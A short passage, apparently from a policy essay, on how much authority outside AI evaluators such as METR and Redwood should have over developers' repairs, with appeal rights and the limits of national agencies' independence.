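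An evaluator can have some authority without full control over a company. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs, so OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. A law could require some activities to stay paused until an evaluator had confirmed the repairs. The evaluator would need protection from pressure, and the developer would need a way to appeal, since the evaluator could be wrong or could delay the developer for too long. The American export order of June shows why a way to appeal matters, since Anthropic thought the order was based on a minor flaw.

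A national agency is also only partly independent of the competition. It has no stake in whether Anthropic or OpenAI leads, but its government may care a great deal whether its own country or China leads. A government that does has many of the same reasons as a company to overrule a warning, and as of December 2026 no international body had the power to stop it.
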